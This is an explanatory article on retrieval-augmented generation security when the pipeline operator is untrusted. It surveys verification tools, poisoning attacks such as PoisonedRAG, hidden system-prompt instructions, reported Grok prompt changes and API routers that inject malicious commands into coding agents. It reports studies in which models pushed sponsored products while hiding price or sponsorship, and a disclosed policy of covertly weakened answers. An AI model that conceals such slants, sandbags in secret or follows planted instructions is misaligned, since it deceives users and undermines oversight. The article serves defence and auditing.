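# Security of retrieval-augmented generation when the operator of the pipeline is untrusted

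## How a retrieval-augmented answer is made, and who the operator is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and adds what it finds to a language model's input. The model then generates an answer from that text. Researchers at Facebook AI Research introduced the method in 2020. Language models have training data that ends at a fixed date, and they sometimes produce fluent but false statements. RAG addresses both weaknesses. Search engines, patent databases and in-house company assistants now use it.

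The operator is the party that runs the RAG system. It chooses the documents, the search method, the ranking, the model and the model's instructions, while the user sees an answer and perhaps some citations. Most research on RAG security assumes the operator is honest, but the user cannot tell from the answer whether the operator did what it promised. Work on this problem has taken four approaches: mathematical proofs of correct execution, processors that shield a program from the machine's owner, moving the work to the user's side, and outside testing backed by legal liability.

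### One question, step by step

When a tenant asks a legal-information service how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent, most of the work of answering is already done. The operator has gathered statutes, court decisions and guidance notes and cut them into passages, the pieces of text that the system stores and retrieves as units. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes passage length as a compromise, because long passages scatter the model's attention and short ones break up the meaning. In a statute, a bad cut can leave the rule in one passage and its exception in the next.

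An embedding model then turned each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that are close together, so the distance between two embeddings can be used to estimate how much their texts differ in meaning.

When the tenant's question arrives, the system embeds it too and searches for the k passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's (the top-k). A second, more accurate model, called a reranker, often then compares each passage with the question and reorders them. The operator's software builds the prompt from its own instructions (the system prompt, which users seldom see), the selected passages, any earlier conversation and the question. The language model writes an answer, and the software selects which passages or links to show under it as citations.

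Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the core of this in one line:

R = LLM(p_sys, q, E_K(q, D))

Here D is the collection, q the question, E_K(q, D) the K passages the search returns, p_sys the system prompt and R the answer. The tenant supplies q, and the operator supplies everything else on the right-hand side, including the choice of LLM.

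How much the passages determine the answer depends partly on the instructions given to the model. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on questions about well-known people and places. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, the model got 83.7% right. When it was told to answer only from the supplied text and given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

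Fasolino also rewrote passages after the search had returned them, which any operator can do. On questions it had previously answered correctly, the model failed to give the right answer 35.7% of the time with one false passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three, compared with 0.4% with none. In many of these cases, the model refused to answer rather than repeating the planted falsehood. The test used only 37 distinct questions and one small model, so the exact figures will not carry over to larger systems, though it is unsurprising that more false passages led to more failures.

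### Two ways to search a large index

The simplest search compares the question with every embedding in the collection, which is exact but slow. Larger systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which checks only a fraction of the collection and may miss some of the closest items. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Meta's search toolkit, suggests that approximate search becomes worthwhile at around 10,000 embeddings. A common measure of its quality is recall@1, the share of queries for which the search returns the true nearest neighbour.

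One widely used design is IVF-PQ, short for inverted file with product quantization. The inverted file sorts the embeddings into clusters, each with a central point, and a query visits only the clusters whose centres lie nearest. With a million embeddings in 1,000 equal clusters and ten clusters visited, the search computes 11,000 distances instead of a million. Product quantization is compression. It subtracts the cluster's centre from the embedding, cuts the remainder into blocks, and replaces each block with the number of the most similar entry in a small codebook. An embedding of 768 numbers, cut into 64 blocks with 256 codebook entries each, shrinks to 64 bytes. Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, set the query out in five steps:

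1. Measure the distance from the question to every cluster centre.
2. Pick the nearest clusters.
3. For each picked cluster, tabulate the distances between the question's blocks and the codebook entries.
4. Score every item in those clusters by looking up its blocks in the table and adding the entries.
5. Return the k items with the smallest totals.

The totals are estimates, so many systems fetch more than the k items they need, perhaps ten times as many, and compute exact distances for those, as *RAIRS* (2026) describes.

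The other design, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), stores the embeddings in a layered graph (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016, *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*). Each embedding is a node with links to its near neighbours. The bottom layer holds all the nodes, and each layer above holds a random fraction of the one below, so links higher up span longer distances. A search starts at a fixed node in the top layer and keeps moving to a neighbour closer to the question. When no neighbour is closer, it drops one layer and continues. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest nodes found so far, up to a set length called ef, and explores outward from the nearest unexplored candidate. It stops when that candidate is farther from the question than the farthest node on the list. A larger ef finds more of the true nearest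 neighbours but takes longer.

The route through an HNSW graph depends on distances measured along the way, which makes the result harder to check. Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026) note in *Atlas* that HNSW, unlike shortest-path search, offers no short certificate of correctness. Checking a result therefore means repeating the whole search.

Approximate search also makes it easier for a dishonest operator to hide deliberate omissions. If the tenant's most relevant passage is missing, she cannot tell from the list of results alone whether the search missed it by chance, the operator set a low search budget to save money, or the operator left it out on purpose.

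### Who holds which role

The client is the user, or the software that sends her question and may check the reply. The publisher wrote or owns the source documents, the model developer trained the language model, and the cloud host owns the machines. An intermediary, such as a company that resells access to several developers' models, passes requests between the other parties. An auditor checks the service on behalf of someone else, such as a regulator, a customer or a court.

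One firm may hold several of these roles. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's AI Overviews among the RAG systems in real use. Google gathers and ranks the web pages, trains the Gemini models and owns data centres, so it is operator, model developer and cloud host, while most of the pages belong to outside publishers. In commercial patent search, an example that Qiu and colleagues use, a firm that searches its own proprietary collection is both publisher and operator, and it may rent the model and the machines.

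A third arrangement separates the roles that the patent firm combines. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an honest data owner builds the index, signs a fingerprint of it and hands it to an untrusted service provider. The client can then check the provider's work against the owner's signature. If one firm is both owner and provider, it still cannot later deny its signature, but no independent party vouches for the index.

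### The outsider and the operator

RAG security research most often studies attacks by an outsider who plants documents in an honest operator's collection. In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither read the collection nor query the language model. The attacker picks a question ("Who is the CEO of OpenAI?") and a false answer ("Tim Cook"), then writes texts that the search must retrieve for that question and that must lead the model to give the false answer. On a standard question set, adding five such texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time, without access to the retriever. If the collection comes from Wikipedia, the attacker could plant the texts by editing pages.

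The attack succeeded less often in later tests. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 poisoning methods against common question sets, and the same version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on that set. Its success rate fell to 11% when they added more texts containing the correct answer, which crowded out the planted ones. An outsider can do little about this because they can only add texts, but an operator can delete the true passages or never collect them. The operator also doesn't need to craft text to get it past its own search engine.

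Little work addresses the second kind of adversary. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 135 studies. Of these, 64 are mainly about attacks, and 42 of those 64 concern material planted before retrieval. Their threat model includes a compromised retriever or generator in some cases, but it focuses on people who act through documents or queries. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) includes insiders among its four types of adversary, but it classifies them by what they can see of the model and the data, which reveals little about what they could change.

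The usual defences depend on an honest operator. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists allowlists of sources, safety classifiers at retrieval time, records of provenance, freshness checks and visible citations. All of these run inside the application, as do the seven defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, so the operator controls them. It can switch a filter off, tune it to discard documents it dislikes, or display a badge for a check that never took place. Filters are still useful against outsiders. A client who receives the passages can also run her own filter, but it can only check what she received and cannot find a missing court decision.

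Operators may also misbehave in different ways. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, if it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles, and malicious if it deviates at will. *P²RAG* (2026), a design for private retrieval, assumes malicious users and two semi-honest servers that do not collude. Its servers might work out what the tenant asked, but they are assumed never to give her a doctored result. Avramov and colleagues instead allow the operator to deviate in any way, and their client sends it the question unencrypted. The two approaches protect the client from different threats, and a system that is secure against one can be vulnerable to the other.

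### What the parties want guaranteed

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Integrity | The passages are unaltered, and the search, prompt and model are the promised ones |
| Completeness | Nothing that the agreed search would have returned is missing |
| Freshness | The operator answered from the current version of the collection |
| Same view | All users who rely on a given version get answers from the same data |
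| Privacy of the question | The operator does not learn what the client asked |
| Confidentiality of the collection | The client learns nothing about the collection beyond the answer and what comes with it |

Completeness is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because Avramov and colleagues define a correct result relative to the index, not the documents. They do so because two indexes over the same documents can return different passages. If the operator left every tenant-friendly decision out of the index, an honest search of that index would still count as correct.

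The last goal protects the operator, but it also rules out the simplest remedy, which is to publish the whole collection so that anyone can repeat the search. Qiu and colleagues point out that many collections are licensed, paywalled or sensitive, so an accused operator cannot clear its name that way. Nothing in the table requires the operator to reply, and their method cannot prevent it from refusing to answer or to produce evidence.

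### The tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash. Changing a comma in the statute produces a completely different hash.

A Merkle tree does the same for a collection. Suppose the service holds four documents, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each of them, then hashes the results in pairs:

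h_AB = H(h_A, h_B)
h_CD = H(h_C, h_D)
root = H(h_AB, h_CD)

It publishes only the root. Later the tenant receives document C with h_D and h_AB. She hashes C herself, combines the result with h_D to get h_CD, combines that with h_AB, and compares the outcome with the published root. If even one word of C has changed, the two will not match. The tenant needs two extra hashes to check a document from a collection of four, and about twenty for a collection of a million. The check shows that C belongs to the collection behind the root, but not that C was the best passage for her question.

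The published root is a commitment, a short value that fixes data in advance so that others can detect a later change. A snapshot is one version of the collection and its index, fixed in this way. A plain hash can reveal which document was committed, because anyone who guesses the document can hash the guess and compare. Commitments that must hide their contents therefore mix in random numbers. A digital signature ties a commitment to its author. The signer uses a secret key, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the signer cannot plausibly deny signing it afterwards.

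A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else about the secret data behind it. For retrieval, Avramov and colleagues prove that there is an index G that matches the published commitment c, and that the agreed search on G for question q returns R. The client knows c, q and R, and learns nothing more about G. The proof requires extra computation because the operator must express the whole search as a set of equations fixed in advance, which have to cover both branches wherever a program would take only one. This favours IVF-PQ, whose steps are regular, over HNSW, whose search path varies with the question.

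Protected hardware is a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's owner. Attestation lets a client check which program the hardware is running. The hardware hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and the client compares the hash with that of the program she expects. She still has to trust the manufacturer and hope that the program leaks nothing through side channels such as timing.

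An operator can still publish one root to the tenant and a different one to her landlord, which is called a split view. The usual defense is a transparency log, a public list that allows new entries and makes any removal detectable. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch falsely issued website certificates. If clients accept only roots that appear in the log, anyone who reads it can see whether the operator has published two roots for the same snapshot. The log's keeper could also show different lists to different people, so clients or independent monitors have to compare what they saw. Qiu and colleagues leave the choice of the current commitment outside their proof and suggest handling it with signed bulletins or transparency logs.

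## What the operator can change at each stage

Suppose a user asks an investment service whether a particular fund's fees are high. The search finds five passages and scores each one for similarity to the question:

- A, 0.91: an independent comparison, with an average fee of 0.6% a year for similar funds
- B, 0.88: the fund's own fee sheet, with a fee of 1.4% a year
- C, 0.84: a worked example of what fees cost over twenty years
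- D, 0.79: a brochure from the fund's manager, who pays the operator to promote the fund
- E, 0.60: a general article about stock markets

With k set to 3, an honest system gives the model A, B and C. The model can then answer that the fund charges more than twice the average. It can add that the extra 0.8 percentage points would cost about $3,400 over twenty years on $10,000 growing at 5% a year before fees.

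The simplest manipulation is to remove A from the collection. The search then returns B, C and D, so the answer gives the correct fee, but the only source left to compare it with is the manager's brochure. The operator could still give a valid proof that it searched the remaining collection correctly. To show that A is missing, someone needs evidence from outside the search, such as an earlier snapshot that included A or the publisher's own list of its documents.

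Alternatively, the operator keeps A and adds 0.10 to D's score during reranking. D rises to 0.89 and second place, which pushes C into fourth and out of the prompt. Any bonus above 0.05, the gap between C and D, would have been enough. The user still learns the average fee, but the brochure has replaced the example of long-run costs. A proof of the ranking would reveal a violation if the operator had promised to rank by similarity alone, but not if its published rule includes a bonus for sponsors. A user who receives the passages and has the embedding model can work out that D's true score is 0.79, but she can't tell that a passage she never received scored 0.84.

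The operator can also leave the retrieval untouched and add a hidden instruction to the system prompt to play down fees. Passages A, B and C all still reach the model, but the answer might describe 1.4% as "within the normal range for a specialist fund" and cite all three. The citations are real, and a user who opens A will find the 0.6% average, but most users won't open it. Checking the search would reveal nothing wrong.

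### The collection and the index

The operator can edit documents as well as leave them out, and small edits are sometimes enough to make the model repeat a falsehood. When Fasolino swapped names or numbers in the retrieved passages, the model repeated a false value in 15.2% of runs, even counting runs where the text contained nothing to swap. It repeated an inserted negation in only 1.1%. A user who sees "0.4%" in a quoted fee sheet has no reason to suspect that the original figure was 1.4%.

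False dates can also change which passages the model reads. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to 100 search results for each question, giving the lowest-ranked passage the newest date. When seven language models reranked the results, all seven favoured passages that looked newer. Passages moved two to five places on average, but one moved 95. In a separate test on pairs of equally relevant passages, giving the preferred passage an old date and the other a new one reversed the model's choice up to 25% of the time on average. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so current rerankers may be less affected by false dates.

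A commitment from the operator doesn't rule out edited or redated documents, because the operator can change a document before committing to it. The publisher would have to sign the text and date together. Even then, the signatures would protect only the documents the operator chose to include.

Splitting is easier to check. An operator could split the fund's fee sheet so that the annual charge is in one passage and an additional performance fee is in the next, which the search may not return. The user would see an accurate but incomplete quotation. If the operator publishes its splitting rule, anyone who has the document can apply the rule and compare the passages. This would reveal cuts that don't follow the rule, but not whether the rule was designed to produce bad cuts.

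The operator's choice of embedding model affects every search. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) trained 120 embedding models with different political and gender biases, and found that the bias of the whole system's output varied roughly linearly with the embedding model's bias. The operator can also build the index so that the search rarely reaches certain passages in the collection. A proof like that of Avramov and colleagues would not reveal this, because it covers only the search of the committed index.

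### The search and the ranking

Many systems rewrite a question before searching. *Manipulating Prompts and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LLM Service Providers* (Kuppa, Nicholls and Le-Khac, 2024), one of the few works to treat the service provider as the attacker, describes search engines in which a language model reformulates the user's question and may do so again after seeing the results. Rewriting often helps because people ask vague questions, but a small change from "are this fund's fees high?" to "what do this fund's fees pay for?" would bring up different passages. Qiu and colleagues' proof takes the question's embedding as given. Unless the client computes the embedding herself or can check how the operator computed it, she could receive a valid proof for a question she didn't ask.

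The operator can save money by reducing the search budget. In the million-embedding example above, searching two clusters instead of ten cuts the number of distances computed from 11,000 to 3,000. The user gets a list that looks normal, perhaps slightly sooner, and may never learn that a better passage was in the third-nearest cluster. To rule this out, the operator must publish its search settings and prove that it used them for the user's question.

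If the fund raised its fee last month, an operator that answers from the previous snapshot will give the old figure. That figure was correct before the change, and the old source would support it. A proof of the search can establish which snapshot the operator used, but the user also needs a trustworthy record of which snapshot is current.

After the search, operators often filter the results for good reasons, such as removing private data or text they have no licence to show. An operator can also use this step to drop an article that criticises a sponsor. A proof that covers only the search does not cover the filtering, so the operator would also have to publish the filtering rules and prove that only results excluded by those rules were removed.

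Reranking gives finer control. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a reranker that sets how likely each position in the prompt is to hold a document from one side or the other, such as left or right in politics. They tested it with four open models on questions that offered two equally acceptable answers. The slant of the output was close to a weighted sum:

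R ≈ w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k

Here E₁ is the slant of the document in the first position, w₁ is how strongly the model responds to that position, and R is the slant of the answers across all questions. The formula predicted the slant of new arrangements in 17 of 24 settings. The weights differed between models, and some were negative, meaning that a document in that position pushed the answers towards the opposite side. Each position mattered less as k grew.

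Zhao and colleagues wanted to reduce bias, but an operator could use the same measurements to increase it. The operator would not need to alter the search engine, because the reranker reorders the search results afterward. The study's questions had no correct answer, so the effect may be weaker where the passages contain a clear fact, such as a fee.

Some operators may openly factor payment into the ranking. *LERA* (2026), a design for advertising in RAG chatbots, uses a language model to judge how well each advertisement fits the user's question and combines that judgment with the advertisers' bids in an auction. A user who knew about this could accept it. To check the ranking, she would need the scoring formula, including any bonus for payment, and proof that the operator applied it.

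### The prompt, the model and the answer

After the passages are selected, the operator can still influence the answer by changing their order. It can also cut passages short to save money or to fit the model's input limit. The user may then open a citation and read a full page when the model received only the first paragraph. She can't detect this from a list of retrieved documents, and would need a commitment to the exact text that went into the model.

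The best evidence on hidden instructions comes from a study of advertising, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 language models acted as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour certain airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

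In a follow-up, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in the models' replies. But when a model brought up the sponsored flight, it concealed the price in 21% of cases on average and the sponsorship in 65%. Checking each sentence for accuracy would therefore miss most of the problem, as it would with the instruction to play down the fund's fees.

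*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%, and for the OpenAI models it fell from 53.0% to zero. This defence is easy and useful, but it worked because both flights were already in the prompt. A table can't include a cheaper flight that the operator removed during retrieval. The system prompt in both studies also only made a suggestion, and an operator could write a strict order instead.

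Hidden instructions also affect what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. When sponsored books merely appeared near the top, people chose them 22.4% of the time in an ordinary search engine and 26.8% of the time in a chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2%. When they also told it to hide the persuasion, the figure was 40.7%, and participants identified the promoted books with only 9.5% accuracy.

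Participants in the book experiment could see several books and pick a lower-ranked one, but a RAG user often sees only the finished answer. A passage that falls out of the top k has no effect on that answer, so the experiment does not show that ranking is harmless in RAG.

The operator can also answer with a cheaper model than the one it promised, or with an altered version of the promised model. Kuppa and colleagues changed an open model's output by adding information to its internal calculations while it was running. This left the stored model file unchanged, so a hash of the file would still match. To rule out such changes, the evidence has to cover the whole run, including the settings. Avramov and colleagues suggest combining their search proof with a separate kind of proof that a committed model produced the output.

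After the model finishes, the operator's software can still delete a warning or soften a sentence before the text reaches the user. If a different company runs the model, that company could sign the model's output, and the user could compare the signed text with what she received. The signature would help little if the operator ran the model itself.

Citations are the user's main means of checking an answer, and the operator's software chooses which ones to display. The operator can attach respected sources that the model never read, or rewrite its own material so that the model cites it more often. Kuppa and colleagues tried such rewriting with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 70 questions in seven categories. Their citation measure rose in six categories, including one where it went from 0 to 33. The experiment is small and the model is old, so the result mainly shows that the approach is feasible.

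With a commitment to the prompt, it is fairly simple to prove that a cited passage was in the prompt, but harder to establish that the passage influenced the answer. One test is to remove the passage and run the model again, though the answer may not change if another passage contains the same fact. In the fund example, the average fee appears only in A, so this test would work well for that part of an honest answer.

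### The manipulations in one table

| Stage | What the operator changes | What the user sees | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Omits, edits or redates them | An answer that matches its sources | Publishers' signatures on text and date, and an outside list of what the collection should contain |
| Splitting | Separates a statement from its exception | An accurate but incomplete quotation | A fair splitting rule that anyone can rerun on the signed documents |
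| Question | Rewrites it before the search | An answer to a slightly different question | Proof that the search used her wording, or a published rewriting rule |
| Embedding model | Chooses or trains one that favours certain texts | Passages that seem relevant | An advance commitment to the model, tests of its bias, and proof that it produced the embeddings |
| Index | Makes some passages hard to reach | What looks like an ordinary search miss | Proof that the index contains every passage and follows a fair published procedure |
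| Search budget | Examines fewer candidates | Somewhat worse passages, perhaps sooner | Proof that the search used the promised settings |
| Snapshot | Answers from an old version | An answer that used to be correct | Proof of which snapshot the operator used, and a public record of the current one |
| Filtering | Drops passages after the search | A list with no visible gap | A published filter, and proof that it removed nothing else |
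| Reranking | Adds a bonus or a penalty | Real passages in a different order | A published scoring formula, and proof of the final order |
| Order and length | Moves passages or cuts them short | Citations to pages that the model read only in part | A commitment to the exact text the model read |
| Hidden instructions | Tells the model what to stress or leave out | Accurate sentences with a slant | The full system prompt, or proof that the operator used one that an auditor had approved |
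| Model | Uses a cheaper or altered one | Fluent text under the promised name | Proof or attestation that covers the model, its settings and the run |
| Output | Edits the finished text | A normal-looking answer | Proof that the displayed text is the model's output |
| Citations | Lists sources that the model did not use | An answer that looks well supported | Proof that each source was in the prompt, and a rerun without it |

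Most of the evidence in the last column concerns a rule that the operator wrote. Proof that the operator followed the rule is of little use if the rule favours a sponsor, so several rows also require someone to judge the rule.

### Targeting

An operator can treat users differently. It usually sees each question in plain text, and it often knows who is asking from an account, a payment or earlier conversations. The investment service could give D its bonus only when the customer has more than $100,000 to invest, and never when the account is new. A journalist who signs up to test the service would then receive A, B and C. A regulator who asks a standard list of questions would also receive them if the operator recognises the list. Sending more questions from the same accounts would not expose the bonus, because the operator would leave it out every time.

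Targeting can also occur when the operator has not asked for it. In Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. The operator's instruction was the same in each case, but the models' behaviour varied with details in the user's request. An auditor who read the system prompt would have found no mention of wealth, and one who tested Gemini 3 Pro only as a poor customer would have badly underestimated how often it recommended the sponsored flight.

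Two kinds of protection address targeting directly. The first lets the user check the answer she received, so she doesn't have to rely on what a tester saw. However, the operator can refuse to supply the evidence for this check, and it can present a refusal to one customer as a technical fault. The second hides information from the operator. If the operator doesn't know who the user is, it can't single her out by name, but a question about a private-banking fund still suggests that she is wealthy. Hiding the question as well removes that clue during retrieval, but the model needs the question to answer it, so whoever runs the model may learn it then.

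### Why an operator might do it

An operator that earns money from particular answers has a reason to manipulate only the questions that affect its income and to keep other answers accurate, because it needs users to trust it. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in language models, lists forms of commercial manipulation that fit this pattern, such as recommending the developer's own products as if the advice were neutral and stressing convenience while playing down price.

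General quality tests are unlikely to detect an operator's instruction to advertise. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to include advertisements lowered its performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. Disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Salvi and colleagues labelled the sponsored books and warned people that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant.

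An operator that wants to save money will search fewer clusters, send fewer passages to the model or use a smaller model. It saves only a little on each question, so it has to do this often, and it usually doesn't care what the question is about. That makes cost-cutting easier to find by testing a random sample of answers. Cost-cutting is also easier to excuse, because every approximate search misses something and a provider can always claim that it was tuning its system. But the fund customer who loses passage A to a small search budget gets the same answer as one whose operator deleted it.

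An operator may censor a topic because a government orders it to or because it wants to avoid trouble, and it may not be free to tell users. It would probably do this by leaving documents out, filtering results or instructing the model to avoid the subject. Users may mistake withheld passages for a gap in the collection, because the system may just say that it doesn't have enough information, as Fasolino's model did when it received only irrelevant passages. Kuppa and colleagues also include influencing public opinion among a provider's possible goals, and an operator could pursue that by promoting some sources as well as hiding others.

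With a compromised insider, the company's managers may want to run an honest service, but an employee, or an intruder with an employee's access, controls part of it. Fasolino describes several places where this could happen, including the document store and the cache or serving software between the search and the prompt. Because the company wants to catch the manipulation, it may welcome controls that a dishonest company would resist, such as internal logs that no single employee can alter. The user can't tell whether the company or an insider is responsible, and a dishonest company can blame an unnamed insider. Proving that the search was correct would not rule out tampering, because an insider can alter passages in the cache after the search has finished.

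## What is known about operators and intermediaries doing it

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice blamed an unnamed employee for a change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. Both changes are well documented because xAI admitted them. There is also good evidence that Anthropic released a model with safeguards that weakened certain answers without telling the user, and that some resellers of model access altered replies on their way to the customer. No public case has come to light of an operator tampering with vector search itself, for example by making passages hard to reach in the index or cutting the search budget. Operators may not be doing it, but if they were, a user would see only a slightly worse list of results.

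### Changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X noticed a new line in the system prompt of the chatbot Grok: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Decoder (2025) reported that the line was among Grok's search instructions. It worked much like a filter applied after the search, because Grok could still retrieve such an article but was not supposed to use it.

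Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that Grok had temporarily refused to use such sources. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. The change is not in dispute, but xAI is the only source for who made it and why.

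The next incident began at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Because Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points, she concluded that someone had hard-coded them and mistakenly made them appear far too often.

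xAI said late the next day that an employee had changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company also said that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The manipulation was easy to notice because it was so clumsy. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, most users would have had little reason to suspect it.

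xAI's published prompts for Grok soon proved incomplete. In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The instruction ended with "No need to repeat this to the user." That week Grok also posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". After experimenting with the prompt, xAI blamed the posts on several lines, including one that told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct".

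Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, found that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand, so the omission could have been either careless or deliberate. Either way, people who relied on the public copy were reading a different prompt from the one in use. Willison also relayed the programmer Ian Bicking's doubt that a changed prompt alone could explain the posts, since similar changes don't push other companies' models that far.

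In the same month, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts before answering questions on controversial topics. Users could see the search terms, which in one case combined Musk's account name with "Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza". xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for what Musk or the company had said. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If that is the whole explanation, a model can slant its own retrieval without anyone intending it. Users would not have seen the problem if the service had hidden the search terms.

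Grok's record may look worse than its competitors' partly because more of it is public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly published its prompts and that Anthropic published those for several of its chat models. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their most advanced systems. A line like the one in Grok's prompt from February could have stayed in one of those three companies' prompts for months, where outsiders could not read it, though there is no evidence that this happened.

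### Deliberately weaker answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with restrictions on several kinds of request. If a user asked about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, the system switched to a less powerful model and told the user. For requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 was meant to give worse answers without telling the user.

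The passage Willison (2026) quoted from Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's safety measures, listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors, or lightly retraining the model. Steering vectors are numbers added to a model's internal calculations while it runs, much as in the experiment by Kuppa and colleagues.

The policy became public because Anthropic disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers objected within hours, and that the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The article documents the policy but no particular weakened answer. It also mentions earlier complaints that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and made it worse. Those complaints are weaker evidence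 of manipulation, since a tool can get worse by accident.

Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester who sent 1,000 randomly chosen requests would have had about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and would still have had to recognise the weaker answer. A company that had built a research assistant on Fable 5 could also have unknowingly passed weakened answers on to its users. In that case, the RAG operator would be honest and the model developer would have made the change.

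### Routers that change what passes through them

An API router forwards requests from a customer's software to the companies that run language models and returns the replies. This lets customers use many models through one account. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the model company. The router can therefore read and change everything sent in either direction.

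Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. Crosley (2026) describes the tests in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers opened an account with each router and sent a coding agent's traffic through it. The agent's model writes commands, called tool calls, for the user's computer to run. The researchers ran every returned command in an isolated environment and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or software package with one an attacker controlled.

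Nine routers, or about 2% of the total, did this; one was paid and eight were free. The researchers also planted login credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and 17 of the free routers led to someone using them. In one more case, a router used a planted cryptocurrency key to take less than $50. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 18 cases of credential abuse, apparently by adding the cryptocurrency case to the other 17.

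Two of the nine routers hid their tampering. One did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other changed commands only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go. Testing would have missed the first router if it stopped within 50 requests, and the second if it used only projects in other languages. Other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

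The sample covers only part of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates, and the study left out invitation-only services and services for large companies. The 2% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a well-known commercial router alters replies.

Customers may not know which routers handle their requests. They choose only the first reseller, which can buy access from a larger reseller, which may use yet another router. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people's traffic began to flow through them, probably without the users' knowledge. The traffic included 440 coding sessions, 401 of which ran commands without asking for approval. The decoys also exposed 99 credentials.

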